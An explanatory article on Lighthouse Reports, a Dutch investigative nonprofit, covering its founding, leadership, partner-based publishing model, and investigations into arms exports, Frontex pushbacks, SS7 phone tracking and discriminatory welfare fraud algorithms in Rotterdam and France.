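# Lighthouse Reports: its founding, its joint investigations, its funding and its work on algorithms

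## How Lighthouse Reports was founded, and who has led it

Lighthouse Reports is a nonprofit investigative newsroom in the Netherlands. It has no news site of its own. It leads investigations into subjects such as migration, surveillance, war and food, and the newspapers and broadcasters that join the reporting publish their own versions. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts more than 200 of these media partners in the first six years. Legally, it is a *stichting*, a Dutch foundation with directors and a supervisory board but no owners.

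At Lighthouse Reports, a "newsroom" is a standing team of editors, specialists and outside journalists who work on one subject, such as borders. The organisation runs several at once and builds each around a skill that it thinks can break new ground. Often that skill is open-source investigation (OSINT), which means reporting from publicly available material such as satellite images, social media posts and ship or flight data. Its reporters also use older methods, including freedom of information requests, which are legal demands that a public body release documents or data. On its *About* page, Lighthouse describes this mix of old and new methods as its way of working.

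### From a partnership to a foundation

In April 2016 two Amsterdam journalists, Ludo Hekman and Klaas van Dijken, released a smartphone app in which actors played asylum seekers from Syria and Guinea. Users chose which questions to ask, then decided whether to let the applicant into the Netherlands. Malo reported in *Smartphone app lets users decide fate of Netherlands refugees* (2016) that the scripts came from real interviews and that the two men wanted to counter the idea that asylum was easy to get.

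News Deeply's profile *Klaas van Dijken and Ludo Hekman* described the two as partners in a company called Butch and Sundance Media. Lighthouse Reports was formerly called Butch and Sundance, according to Netwerk Mediawijsheid's undated partner entry, *Lighthouse Reports*.

The foundation absorbed a business called Lighthouse Report VOF in 2019, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Annual financial report 2019*. A VOF is a general partnership, in which two or more partners run a company together and share liability for it (Dutch Chamber of Commerce, KVK, *Vennootschap onder firma (general partnership, VOF)*). The foundation added the partnership's balance sheet of 30 June 2019 to its own books. This included €40,725 in reserves, of which €30,000 went back to the "former owners".

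Lighthouse does not name the former owners in those accounts. They were most likely Hekman and van Dijken, the partners in Butch and Sundance, but someone else could have joined before 2019. The partnership's starting date is also uncertain. The earliest sign of the new name is in the 2018 programme of Dataharvest, an investigative journalism conference, which lists Hekman as director of Lighthouse Reports. However, the profile is undated, and Hekman could have updated it later. Partners must enter a VOF in the Chamber of Commerce's register, so an extract should settle both points.

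The foundation itself dates from March 2019. Lighthouse gave the date as 8 March in its first accounts, and as 6 March in its *Annual report 2021* and *Annual report 2022* (2023). Its *Annual Financial Report 2025* gives 6 February as the start of operations. The foundation's formal purpose is to research and promote "the democratic legal order", which it does by carrying out journalistic projects, supporting those of others and running training courses.

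Lighthouse Reports is based in Utrecht, though many descriptions still place it in Amsterdam. Its first office was in Amsterdam, at Oudeschans 35, and it called itself an Amsterdam nonprofit in its annual report for 2020. The development-sector directory Devex repeats the phrase in *Lighthouse Reports Foundation (Stichting Lighthouse Reports)*. The accounts for 2021 give Utrecht as both the registered office and the place of work, and the address, Trans 3, has not changed since. The auditor still wrote "in Amsterdam" in a May 2023 letter attached to accounts with the Utrecht address on the cover. The city matters less than it would for a local paper, since the team of about 30 works from four continents, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Daniel Howden*.

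### Who the founders are

Daniel Howden, the subject of that profile, is Lighthouse's managing director, but sources differ on whether he is also a founder. One common version names only Hekman and van Dijken. The media trade association FIPP calls Howden "Founder and MD" in *Making an impact*, the 2025 Dataharvest programme listed him as founder and lead journalist, and GIJN calls him a "co-founder". Lighthouse Reports calls van Dijken a "co-founder" on its own site. BIRN Summer School's *Ludo Hekman*, a speaker's profile for a journalism course, describes Hekman as both "founder" and "one of the founders".

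Much of the disagreement comes from treating the partnership and the foundation as one organisation. Hekman and van Dijken were in business together before the foundation existed, under a name they later changed to Lighthouse. Nothing ties Howden to that earlier company, but he alone signed the foundation's first accounts, as director, in June 2020, and he told a FIPP congress about his thinking "when setting up Lighthouse". On this evidence, the two Dutchmen started the business and all three men have a fair claim to have founded the foundation. Howden was therefore not the sole founder, though leaving him out is hard to defend.

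Their earlier careers help explain what they built. Van Dijken had been a conflict reporter in eastern and central Africa and in Afghanistan. Hekman had worked in print, television and online, and was interested in technology and new ways of telling complicated stories. Howden had spent most of his career as a correspondent for the Guardian, the Economist and the Independent, then left journalism for a while to work at a technology start-up. He told the FIPP congress that he learned about venture capital, collaborative work and managing remote teams there. He returned to journalism through a "largely non-profit newsroom", where he had time to think about which subjects needed covering. He did not name the newsroom in that talk, but it was presumably Refugees Deeply, a specialist site on migration where he was senior editor.

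Charlotte Alfred, the managing editor of Refugees Deeply, was also working with Lighthouse by 2020 and is now senior editor there. The site belonged to News Deeply, which published the profile of Hekman and van Dijken, so the three founders may well have met through it.

### The EU Arms project

Lighthouse became known for its reporting on arms, and wrote in its annual report for 2020 that "the arms tracking newsroom defined the early phase of Lighthouse." The work began as a joint project with Bellingcat, which specialises in open-source investigation, on what happens to European arms after a government has licensed their export.

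EU member states have agreed on rules for arms export licences, known as the Common Position. Its second criterion requires governments to refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the equipment for internal repression, and to take special care with countries where UN or European bodies have found serious human rights violations. A licence records only where a weapon is meant to go, so someone has to investigate to find out how the buyer used it.

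From January 2018, Lighthouse set up temporary newsrooms in six European countries, according to Bellingcat's *Dangerous Goods*. Working in short sprints, journalists and people from civil society groups learned open-source methods and then applied them together. They searched social media for footage of a weapon in use, used landmarks and other clues to work out where and when it was filmed, and checked the result against the export rules. The investigation eventually covered more than 100 arms deals, according to BIRN Summer School.

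In a Spanish case, the team tracked at least one of the Saudi air force's Airbus A330 tankers, which refuel bomber jets in mid-air, crossing into Yemen, where Saudi airstrikes were killing civilians. The Spanish group Iberia had converted the tankers from a civilian configuration. The investigators placed the planes at La Muñoza, an airport site in Madrid, and found an employee on LinkedIn who said he had serviced the A330. According to Spanish government figures, more than €101 million in spare parts for refuelling aircraft went to Saudi Arabia in 2016. Iberia and Airbus confirmed that maintenance took place in Saudi Arabia but would not say what it consisted of.

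The facts in this case are better established than the legal claim. Bellingcat wrote that the Common Position prohibits maintenance of military equipment for countries that commit atrocities, but the passage it quotes is about granting export licences. Lighthouse then spent much of 2020 working on maintenance contracts, which it estimates can make up 80 percent of a defence deal's value, and took legal advice on them. That year Hannah Neumann, a German member of the European Parliament, pushed for tighter EU control of arms exports and made sure that it covered spare parts and maintenance. Lighthouse says she cited its work. She would have had less reason to insist on including maintenance if the existing rules had clearly covered it.

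The project came closest to stopping exports in Belgium. According to *Belgium sells air power to Saudis and ‘cop killer’ guns Mexico cartels* (2019), the reporters first read the arms export reports published by Belgium's regional governments to pick out the most questionable destinations. They then looked for the weapons, mainly in videos of the war in Yemen that the Saudi authorities and their Houthi opponents posted every day. The newspaper Le Soir, the magazine Knack and the broadcaster VRT published the results in May 2019. Some of the stories were about Bahrain, which had used Belgian armoured vehicles against protesters in 2011, and others were about Mexican drug cartels with armour-piercing guns from FN Herstal. The Walloon region owns FN Herstal and also grants export licences.

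The most damaging story was about gun turrets. Wallonia had licensed a Belgian company to supply them under a contract with Canada, for light armoured vehicles going to the Saudi Arabian National Guard. The reporters found that the Guard was fighting in Yemen, which contradicted the Belgian authorities' only defence of the sale. Part of their proof was a tweet in which a father shared a Snapchat update from his son, the Guard's spokesman, who was apparently in Yemen. The tweet alone would be weak evidence of a military deployment, but the reporters also had other evidence.

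Alexander De Croo, then deputy prime minister, soon called for the exports to stop, and the head of the Walloon government promised to look into the findings. Amnesty International and other groups asked for a parliamentary inquiry. These responses had no legal force, but a group of Belgian NGOs also went to court. In September 2019 they explained why they were suing the Walloon government over permits for arms that might end up in Yemen, and the Council of State, Belgium's highest administrative court, suspended several Walloon export permits to Saudi Arabia.

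Lighthouse writes that its investigation prompted the NGOs to intervene, but the NGOs had also tried on their own to get the licence documents before they contested the permits. The reporting clearly took away the government's stated excuse in public, four months before the NGOs' announcement. The NGOs brought the case and the court suspended the permits. Lighthouse makes no claim about how much the footage from Yemen influenced the judges.

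Lighthouse replaced its temporary newsrooms with permanent ones. By the time of its report on 2020, it had teams on arms, borders, migration and plastic waste, and was preparing a surveillance newsroom. Bashar Deeb, who started as an open-source investigator on the arms project, and Maud Jullien, who led some of its teams, are still in the core team, the group who work for Lighthouse regularly.

### Directors and supervisory board

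Howden, van Dijken and Hekman ran the foundation together in its early years. All three names appear under the accounts dated 5 May 2023, so Hekman left after that, but the exact date and reason are unclear. In the accounts for 2025, Ariadne Papagapitos's name appears in place of Hekman's.

Papagapitos is not a journalist by background, unlike Hekman, who had come from reporting and had helped to pioneer the arms investigations. Before Lighthouse she directed the peacebuilding programme at the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, an American foundation, advised other foundations on forced migration and co-founded Localized, a start-up that helps young people in developing markets find work, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Ariadne Papagapitos*. Lighthouse's team page lists her as impact director, in charge of getting findings to people who can act on them. With Papagapitos among the directors, the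 organisation's leadership covers impact work as well as journalism.

A supervisory board oversees the directors. It monitors the financial reporting, agrees with the directors on the size of the reserves and must authorise any use of them. Its members are unpaid, according to Lighthouse Reports' accounts for 2025, although the foundation's rules allow them a modest allowance.

The first board, in 2019, had five members. Maria Margaronis, a BBC radio documentary maker and London correspondent of The Nation, chaired it. Andrew Feinstein, a former member of parliament in South Africa, had written a book on the global arms trade, which was relevant because the organisation then mostly tracked weapons. The other members were Sarah Stillman of the New Yorker, the tax adviser Hans Bergwerff and the entrepreneur Guido van Nispen. Van Nispen stepped down in autumn 2020, and Bergwerff had left by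 the time of the 2022 accounts. Tuesday Reitano, a specialist in organised crime, had joined by the end of the second year.

Margaronis and Feinstein both resigned on 31 December 2025. Lighthouse gives no reason in the accounts. It still lists both as board members in the annual report of June 2026 and in Lighthouse Reports' *Standard form publication requirement General ANBI* (2026), a disclosure form for Dutch public-benefit organisations. Lighthouse was probably listing the board as it stood during 2025, the year that both documents cover. The form also shows that Margaronis had already handed over the chair to Alyna Smith, with Reitano as treasurer. The two resignations leave a board of four: Smith, Reitano, Gauri van Gulik and Stillman, the only one of them who has served since 2019.

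## How a joint investigation works, from Frontex to phone tracking

Lighthouse's founders decided early on to publish their stories only through partners. Howden gave the FIPP congress a financial reason. He estimated that nonprofit investigative newsrooms tend to spend about 40 percent of their budgets on their own platforms, which attract "small but loyal audiences". He argued that these sites add almost nothing to a story's impact, because a larger commercial outlet has nearly always published it too. Without a platform, Lighthouse could spend all of the first money it raised on investigations.

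Howden cited no survey for the 40 percent, so it is an insider's estimate. Lighthouse's own saving is easier to check. In its 2025 accounts, Lighthouse Reports put web development at €13,150, about half a percent of its spending. Staff time on the site would be extra.

Another reason was to avoid competing with newspapers for readers. Lighthouse Reports wrote in its annual report for 2020 that its choice "not to build a competitor" made the collaborations possible. The founders also wanted to reach readers across Europe, which no single outlet does. In Lighthouse Reports' *2021 Annual Report*, Howden recalled that other nonprofits were then forming around one skill or one country, like Disclose in France. He admitted that not everyone had thought a small team with broad skills and no public brand was a good idea.

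### From idea to publication

According to Lighthouse Reports' *FAQ*, staff consider ideas for new joint investigations year-round. Everyone can comment, but the editors of each newsroom decide which ideas to pursue and who works on them.

The editors look for well-researched ideas about hidden, systemic wrongdoing that affects more than one country and takes a team to uncover. They also ask whether the story leaves room for new methods, fits an existing newsroom, is feasible and could lead to change. Not every story meets every criterion. One 2025 investigation, for example, was about bias in the criminal justice system of only one country, Norway.

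Lighthouse then decides which audience it wants to reach and recruits outlets to match. Any kind of outlet can join, from local to international, as long as the partners do not compete with each other. Several outlets from the same country can still take part, as the magazine Der Spiegel and the public broadcasters ARD and ZDF have done in Germany.

Partners have to put in reporting time and share everything they find with the whole team. Each then writes or films its own version, and Lighthouse does not dictate how to tell the story. It does commit to making sure that partners meet high standards of accuracy, though the FAQ gives no procedure for a partner that refuses a correction. Lighthouse posts a short summary and an explanation of its methods on its own site. For investigations that rely heavily on data, the explanation is meant to be detailed enough for others to reproduce the work.

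The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, which led the Panama Papers, has a standing network of member journalists, who join by invitation. Lighthouse has no members and puts together a new coalition for each story. Bellingcat, its partner on the arms project, publishes on its own site, so it can decide for itself what to run and when.

### Frontex and the Aegean pushbacks

A pushback forces people back across a border without giving them a chance to ask for asylum. By 2020 there was strong evidence that Greek police and coast guards were doing this to people arriving from Turkey. Frontex, the EU's border agency, had ships and aircraft in the same waters. Its director told members of the European Parliament that he knew of the pushbacks but denied that Frontex had taken part.

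Frontex would not disclose everything it had deployed in the Aegean, so the reporters compiled their own list of deployments. Lighthouse Reports' *Pushbacks in Greece undertaken with support or connivance of EU super agency* (2020) describes how they also logged every suspected pushback from March 2020 on and compared the two lists to see where Frontex had been nearby. They added video, leaked documents and interviews with migrants and Frontex staff.

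The partners were Der Spiegel, ARD, Bellingcat and Japan's TV Asahi. They published in October 2020 and found six incidents. Frontex had actively taken part in one, was present at another and was near four more, according to *Frontex at Fault*, a summary by IJ4EU, which partly funded the work. In a video from June, a Frontex boat blocks a dinghy and later speeds across its bow, Business Recorder reported.

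The word "complicit", which several partners used in their headlines, therefore covers very different conduct. In the four incidents that happened near Frontex crews, the case for complicity depends on what the crews must have noticed. Associated Press (2020) reported Bellingcat's argument that a pushback "would likely have been visible on radar" or to the naked eye. The argument is plausible, but it is much weaker evidence than the video.

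Each partner added its own reporting. Der Spiegel used confidential sources to report that Frontex censored internal reports of pushbacks and that its incident system had officially recorded only one. ARD interviewed an expert in international law, who said that Frontex broke the law by failing to intervene.

Frontex said it was looking into the accusations. It also said it had no mandate to investigate what member states do, according to EU Reporter. It had raised two incidents with Greece, found no evidence of illegal acts in one and was still examining the other.

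The European Commission called an extraordinary meeting of the Frontex management board for 10 November, according to *Frontex*, a news item from ECRE, an alliance of refugee organisations. The board set up a working group, and the European Parliament formed a scrutiny group. Van Dijken gave evidence to the scrutiny group on 10 May 2021, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Lighthouse Investigators Testify at European Parliament*. Lighthouse calls its findings instrumental in creating that group. *Frontex investigations* (2021), by the civil liberties organisation Statewatch, supports much of this claim. It describes an "unprecedented activation of accountability mechanisms" that followed allegations backed by the media consortium's evidence.

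Reporters later obtained data from Frontex's database of operations. *Frontex's internal data shows EU border agency involved in mass pushbacks* (Lighthouse Reports, 2022) raised the count to at least 22 verifiable cases in which people were put on life rafts before being pushed back to Turkey. Der Spiegel was again a partner. The new partners were Le Monde in France, and Republik and SRF Rundschau in Switzerland.

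### The "shadow armies"

Thousands of people had described beatings by masked men at the EU's borders, but governments had denied their accounts. In 2021 Lighthouse set out to get pictures of the beatings, identify the men and find out who paid them. Lighthouse Reports' *Shocking evidence links violence against asylum seekers in EU to state security* (2021) describes eight months of work in Croatia, Romania and Greece.

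In Croatia, reporters built a network of local sources who could tell them exactly where pushbacks happened. They then spent weeks in the forest with long lenses and a drone, and filmed 11 pushbacks at five places on the border with Bosnia. Stickings (2021) reported in *Migrants beaten with sticks to force them from EU borders* that some went undercover as fishermen. In one violent video, three of the four masked men carry a type of baton that Croatia issues only to its Intervention Police. Officers from that force told ARD that the pushbacks were part of a national operation called "Koridor".

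The team also found documents in the EU's tender database showing that an EU fund paid for the officers' jackets, accommodation and daily allowances. The documents link EU money to the border operations, but they do not prove that anyone in Brussels knew about the beatings.

For Greece, the evidence was less direct. The reporters collected 635 videos of alleged pushbacks at sea, at least 15 of which showed masked men. Current and former senior coast guard officers watched the footage and identified the men as members of elite Greek units. In Romania, the team set up remote cameras, of the kind hunters use, and filmed police pushing people back to Serbia.

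Libération published the Romanian videos, while the broadcaster RTL Croatia and the weekly Novosti covered the Croatian police. SRF Rundschau told the story of Nazila, a 16-year-old Afghan who had tried three times to cross the border and claim asylum.

The European Commission called the Croatian footage "very concerning". ECRE's *Balkan Route* reports that Romania denied any involvement, even though one masked man had official insignia on his jacket. Croatia suspended police officers and, by Lighthouse's account, admitted for the first time that pushbacks took place. It claimed that no other officers were involved, and ECRE reported that Croatia still denied a systemic problem. Lighthouse also says that Greece and Romania opened their first independent investigations.

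Asylum seekers later told Lighthouse that violence at the Croatian border had fallen and that claiming asylum had become easier. Lighthouse gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how widespread or lasting the improvement was. The investigation won an impact award from IJ4EU, the fund that had supported the Frontex work, as ECPMF's *2023 IJ4EU Impact Award Winner* (2023) announced.

### Surveillance Secrets

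The investigation into First Wap, a phone-tracking company based in Jakarta, began in 2024, when Lighthouse reporter Gabriel Geiger found an archive on the deep web, the part of the internet that search engines do not index. The archive held 1.5 million records of attempts to locate phones, covering more than 14,000 numbers in over 160 countries. Most of the records date from 2007 to 2014.

First Wap's software, Altamides, exploits a weakness in SS7, the system that phone networks use to exchange control messages. For example, a network needs these messages to find a customer who is abroad and deliver a text. The designers of SS7 assumed that only trustworthy operators would use it, according to *Global Titles and Mobile Network Security* (2025), a decision by Ofcom, the UK's telecoms regulator. Anyone who gains access may therefore be able to trick a network into revealing a phone's location.

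The archive listed phone numbers but no names. Lighthouse and a German newsroom, paper trail media, spent months finding out whose numbers they were. They sorted the numbers into clusters of people linked by time or place, which made it easier to see why someone might want to track them. According to IJ4EU's *Surveillance Secrets*, they identified 1,500 people, or roughly one for every ten numbers.

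More than 70 journalists from 14 outlets took part, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Surveillance Secrets*. The European Press Prize's *The Surveillance secrets team* (2026) puts the number at more than 80. Many looked for people from their own countries. Austria's Der Standard found Red Bull employees, NRK found a Norwegian telecoms executive, and Haaretz found Israeli lawyers and businessmen. One target was a senior editor at Tempo, the Indonesian partner.

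The archive could show who had been tracked, but not how First Wap chose its customers. To find out, two reporters went undercover in June 2025 at ISS World, a surveillance trade fair in Prague. Geiger explained in GIJN's *Investigating Location-Tracking Surveillance Systems* (2026) that journalists are not allowed in. One of the reporters, with a hidden camera in his jacket, posed as a consultant for a mining company whose owner was under sanctions and which wanted to disrupt environmental protests.

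Günther Rudolph, First Wap's sales director, said that he could go to prison for such a deal but that "we can find a way". The plan was to hide the connection behind a new shell company. No sale followed, so the recording shows only what Rudolph was willing to discuss.

The main finding, published in October 2025, was that the software had spread well beyond governments, although surveillance companies have long maintained that only state agencies use their tools, to fight serious crime. One man used Altamides to follow a woman for ten months, and documents showed that KCS Group, a British corporate investigations firm, used it in its work for private clients. KCS said that it "has not been involved in selling or using inappropriate surveillance materials".

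First Wap denied any illegal activity. It said that it does no tracking itself and does not know how customers use Altamides once it is installed. It attributed the Prague conversations to "misunderstandings" and said its executives had discussed only what was technically feasible.

The clearest consequence was that Telecom Liechtenstein, whose network had carried hundreds of thousands of First Wap's tracking queries, dropped the company, according to Lighthouse Reports. Moritz Körner, a member of the European Parliament, urged the European Commission to stop telecoms operators from giving spyware companies illegal access to their networks. Amnesty International called for an investigation in its statement *Europe* (2025), but was careful to present the findings as allegations.

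Lighthouse also lists a British ban among the results, but the ban came almost six months before Surveillance Secrets was published. Some British operators had been leasing out Global Titles, the phone numbers that route SS7 messages, and outsiders used them to track people. Ofcom banned new leases on 22 April 2025, after a consultation that began in July 2024. Lighthouse says the regulator cited its reporting, which would have to mean earlier stories.

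### More countries, and new reporters

In 2020, 37 media partners joined at least one newsroom, and Lighthouse was directly involved in 92 media productions. The list of partners for 2025 has about 40 names, hardly more than in 2020. The total of more than 200 partners over six years is cumulative, so it doesn't show rapid growth.

The geography of the work has changed much more. Lighthouse's partners in 2025 include outlets from Afghanistan, Syria, Jordan, Sudan, Indonesia and the Philippines. That year it reported on killings in Sudan, a reforestation programme in the Philippines and deaths during French police operations at sea off Mayotte, in the Indian Ocean. Syrian and international reporters from six outlets worked together for nine months on an investigation into children whom the Assad regime had taken from their parents.

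Lighthouse has also trained early-career journalists through a six-week course called the Lighthouse Sessions, in which they learn investigative methods and then join a real investigation. In 2021 some of them worked for a month on illegal oil dumping in European waters, and ten outlets published the results. The plastic waste newsroom also grew out of the Sessions. Lighthouse openly uses the course to look for future contributors.

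### What the model costs

An organisation that publishes through other outlets may get little of the credit. Associated Press began its account of the Frontex findings with Bellingcat, which had published its own detailed article, and named Lighthouse as a co-investigator. Statewatch named Der Spiegel, ARD and Bellingcat as members of the consortium, but not Lighthouse, which had led the work on Greek pushbacks since March. TRT World's *Probe finds refugees face illegal pushback at Greece, Croatia borders* attributed the shadow armies story to Der Spiegel and listed Lighthouse last among the participants.

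Partners have been more generous with credit. Bulman, now an investigations editor at Lighthouse, credited it with the evidence in the second paragraph of her Independent article. Mother Jones' *Exposing a Global Surveillance Empire* (2026) names both Lighthouse and Geiger. The problem is mostly with outlets that pick up the story later and cite whichever version they know.

Howden argues that public recognition matters less than having skills that partners lack. He asked the FIPP congress why, without such skills, Der Spiegel or the Washington Post would work with a small unit that has no public brand. Lighthouse therefore hires data scientists, financial investigators and people who can reconstruct events in 3D. Their skills help persuade editors to work with it, but readers who have never heard of Lighthouse still need another way to judge its work.

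Lighthouse also depends on those editors for space to publish its findings. The European Press Prize lists 34 pieces from Surveillance Secrets. Nine are from Der Standard, which had a local angle because First Wap's founder is Austrian. Le Monde and Der Spiegel have one each. Lighthouse says that partners know best how to reach their own audiences, but a finding that interests none of them would hardly appear outside the summary on Lighthouse's site.

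It made at least one exception, in 2021, when it scored 18 European countries on their policies for vaccinating undocumented migrants and published all the results on its own small website. Outlets in eight countries then used the data for their own stories, so the site attracted partners.

The cost of coordination is harder to estimate. Surveillance Secrets needed two organisations to run it, and its credits include several fact-checkers, a lawyer and editors in many countries. Partners' own staff do much of this work, and their time does not appear in Lighthouse's accounts. The 40 percent that Howden hoped to save is therefore not all a net saving, because partners now do some of the publishing work and some of the money goes on coordinating them.

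## How welfare algorithms became a main subject

In 2020, Lighthouse Reports was preparing a surveillance newsroom to examine the tools that governments buy to monitor people, such as facial recognition and predictive policing. It also wanted to convince large European media that they could investigate these tools by working together. The newsroom's first big story, produced with Der Spiegel and the Guardian in April 2021, showed how deeply the American data-analysis company Palantir was involved with European police forces, intelligence agencies, health services and civil aviation.

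The first welfare story followed in December. Lighthouse and the Dutch broadcaster VPRO had obtained the source code of an algorithm that gave every benefit recipient in Rotterdam a risk score to help the city decide whom to investigate for fraud. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, the city had investigated thousands of people with high scores since 2018, and hundreds had lost their benefits.

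By then Lighthouse had a team for this kind of work. Gabriel Geiger, who had covered technology for Vice's site Motherboard, started working with it in 2021. Eva Constantaras, who had trained data journalists in developing countries, was an associate by 2020 and later became data editor. Htet Aung was a data scientist who specialised in machine learning, and Justin-Casimir Braun joined as a data fellow after working with the digital rights group AlgorithmWatch.

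The reporters combined two methods that journalists usually use separately. They obtained the code and documents through freedom of information requests, then used statistical tests, called algorithm audits, to show whom the program selected. The December 2021 audit was only partial because Rotterdam had not released the data it had used to build the program.

### Inside the Rotterdam model

Over two years the team sent more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries. They contacted dozens of cities, and Rotterdam became the main case because it was the only one that agreed to share its code, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). The city also sent the list of variables, its own evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. It handed over the finished model when faced with possible court action.

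The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. The reporters looked at the code behind the charts and found the real records there, without names or postcodes. They immediately moved the files to a secure location and restricted access to them. The city said that the disclosure "should not have happened" and asked them to delete the data. After consulting privacy experts and media lawyers, the reporters decided to keep the data for their analysis and delete it after publication.

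The records came from people the city had already investigated. There were nearly 13,000 of them, judging by the percentages in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues. Rotterdam had labelled each case as fraud or no fraud, and the model looked for patterns that separated the two. But the city had picked only some of these people at random. It had investigated others after anonymous tips, or because they belonged to a group it was checking, such as young men in one neighbourhood. A pattern in the data could therefore come from the city's choice of whom to investigate.

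The data also contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. Age was nonetheless the most important variable in the model.

The model used 315 variables, including the length of a person's last relationship and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. It ran each person's data through 500 decision trees, short series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is your gender female?" Each tree produced a number and corrected for the errors of earlier trees. The model combined these numbers into a score between 0 and 1, and the city ranked everyone by score.

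The reporters first tested the model by comparing the scores of real groups, such as men and women. Then they made two copies of the data, set everyone in one copy to male and everyone in the other to female, and scored both. Because nothing else differed between the copies, any gap in scores came from gender. They counted the top tenth of scores as high risk, as Rotterdam's code did.

When the reporters changed everyone's Dutch from proficient to poor in the data, the model flagged 2.22 times as many people. When they changed only gender, it flagged women 1.25 times as often as men. Parents were about 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall, but recording everyone as having one child raised the number of people flagged by only 9 percent. Most of the gap for parents therefore came from other traits that parents tend to share.

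In the most striking result, the model flagged a migrant mother more than five times as often as a single Dutch man. The team had built these profiles from traits it already knew would raise or lower scores, so the comparison is an extreme case. The top tenth of scores would also cover about 3,000 of Rotterdam's 30,000 recipients, more than the 1,000 to 1,500 the city typically investigated each year.

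Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50 percent better than random selection. Random checks found some irregularity in about 21 percent of cases, so the improvement would bring that to roughly 32 percent, and more than two in three investigations would still find nothing. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's performance, called it "essentially random guessing", which goes a little too far.

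Rotterdam accepted the main findings and said that its own tests had produced similar results. It had changed the variables four times before suspending the model in 2021, and it agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. It would not share details of the replacement it was developing. The city's code contained a script to check for bias by gender, age, district and relationship status, but Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used the script.

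Rotterdam stopped using the system in 2021, before Lighthouse's investigation, after criticism from government-backed auditors, according to a story on the website of the Rainforest Journalism Fund. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, instead dates its end to 2023, after the investigation. Feathers (2023) also overstated the harm in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, writing that Rotterdam had used the model to deny benefits to tens of thousands of people, which is about as many as the city had on welfare.

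The March 2023 series, Suspicion Machines, also covered other countries. WIRED published four parts, one of them about Denmark, where the benefits agency combined data on people's travel and relationships into fraud scores. Copenhagen took up only 13 percent of the cases that the agency's data-mining unit flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes a much cruder Dutch system, a scorecard that was in effect a spreadsheet. The scorecard was phased out nationally in 2020, but several municipalities kept using software that made the same calculation.

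### When a higher score is unfair

A city could argue that a fraud model should give some groups higher scores. If young people make more mistakes in their claims, a good model will select more of them. Testing this argument requires data on who turned out to have done something wrong, which Rotterdam did not release. The American newsroom ProPublica had such data for *Machine Bias*, its investigation of a program that scored criminal defendants, and used it to show that the program wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones.

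To see why the missing data matters, suppose a program checks 100 people in each of two groups, and errors are more common in group B.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with an error in their claim | 20 | 50 |
| People with a correct claim | 80 | 50 |
| Rightly selected | 8 | 20 |
| Wrongly selected | 8 | 20 |
| Share of selections that are wrong | 50% | 50% |
| Share of people with correct claims who face an investigation | 10% | 40% |

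In both groups, the program catches 40 percent of the errors, and half of its selections are wrong. A person in group B who has done nothing wrong is still four times as likely to be investigated as a similar person in group A, even though an official could fairly call the matching rates equal treatment.

Let p be the share of a group with errors in their claims, d the share of those errors that the program catches, and w the share of its selections that are wrong. The risk that the program selects someone with a correct claim is then d × p/(1 − p) × w/(1 − w). If d and w are the same for two groups but p differs, this risk must differ too, unless the program catches no errors or makes no wrong selections.

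Braun and colleagues concede that they could not measure any of this in Rotterdam. They argue that the recorded fraud rate is doubtful, because a group that investigators check more often will have more recorded fraud. That is a good reason to distrust the city's data, but it does not show that the groups' real rates were equal. The audit proves that language and gender changed people's scores, but it is still unknown whether the model was also wrong more often about women or migrants.

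### France's family benefits agency

Cnaf, the agency that runs family benefits in France, scores more than 13 million households. In 2021 it responded to a request from Lighthouse and AlgorithmWatch by releasing code with the variable names hidden. An appeal failed, and Lighthouse put the story aside. The campaign groups La Quadrature du Net and Changer de Cap then persuaded the French commission on access to documents that Cnaf should release older versions of the code, according to Lighthouse Reports' *France's Digital Inquisition*.

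Le Monde made a new request in June 2023. It received readable code for the models used from 2010 to 2014 and from 2014 to 2020, but most variables in the current model stayed hidden. Lighthouse and Le Monde published their audit that December.

The French model is simpler than Rotterdam's. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France’s Mass Profiling Machine* explains that the 2014 version has 33 variables and gives each possible answer a fixed weight, from −0.81 to +0.89. The program adds up the weights and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. A total of zero gives a score of 0.5, and the largest weight alone would raise that to 0.71. The reporters used 0.6 as their approximate cutoff because 89 percent of the people flagged had at least that score.

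They had no records of real claimants, so they made up profiles. They fixed a few traits, such as having children and a low income, and varied everything else. A family with a stable income had an average score of 0.33, while a person who worked and received disability benefit averaged 0.66. Small details could also matter, and someone with a score of 0.52 could cross the cutoff because their last email to the agency was three to four months old, though the score fell again in the fifth month.

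These averages are imprecise because the calculation treats every total between a profile's lowest and highest possible value as equally likely, which is not true of real families. Older figures from Cnaf are consistent with them, though. In 2015, single parents faced more than twice as many investigations as their share of recipients would suggest.

Cnaf also had better training data than Rotterdam, because it used households it had investigated at random. Its model seems to work better too. About 35 percent of the households it flagged had to repay money, compared with roughly 15 percent in random checks from 2016 and 2017. The figures come from different years, but they suggest that the model does better than random selection. The dispute in France is more about whether an agency may use poverty and disability to predict mistakes, even if they do predict them. La Quadrature du Net's *CAF*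 adds that the agency trained the model to find overpayments, not deliberate fraud, and that overpayments are concentrated among people on minimum benefits.

Cnaf said that it chose its variables "without discriminatory intent" and that some checks end with the agency paying people more. Its director, Nicolas Grivel, confirmed that Cnaf had never audited any of its models for bias.

On 15 October 2024, fifteen organisations asked the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, to stop the system, according to Amnesty International's *France* (2024). Ten more, including the trade union CGT, had joined them by January 2026. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF’s discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) says that the French rights ombudsman, in an opinion to the court, supported the claim of discrimination, and that a 2025 internal Cnaf study acknowledged discriminatory effects. The plaintiffs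 expected a public hearing in spring 2026 and wanted the judges to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

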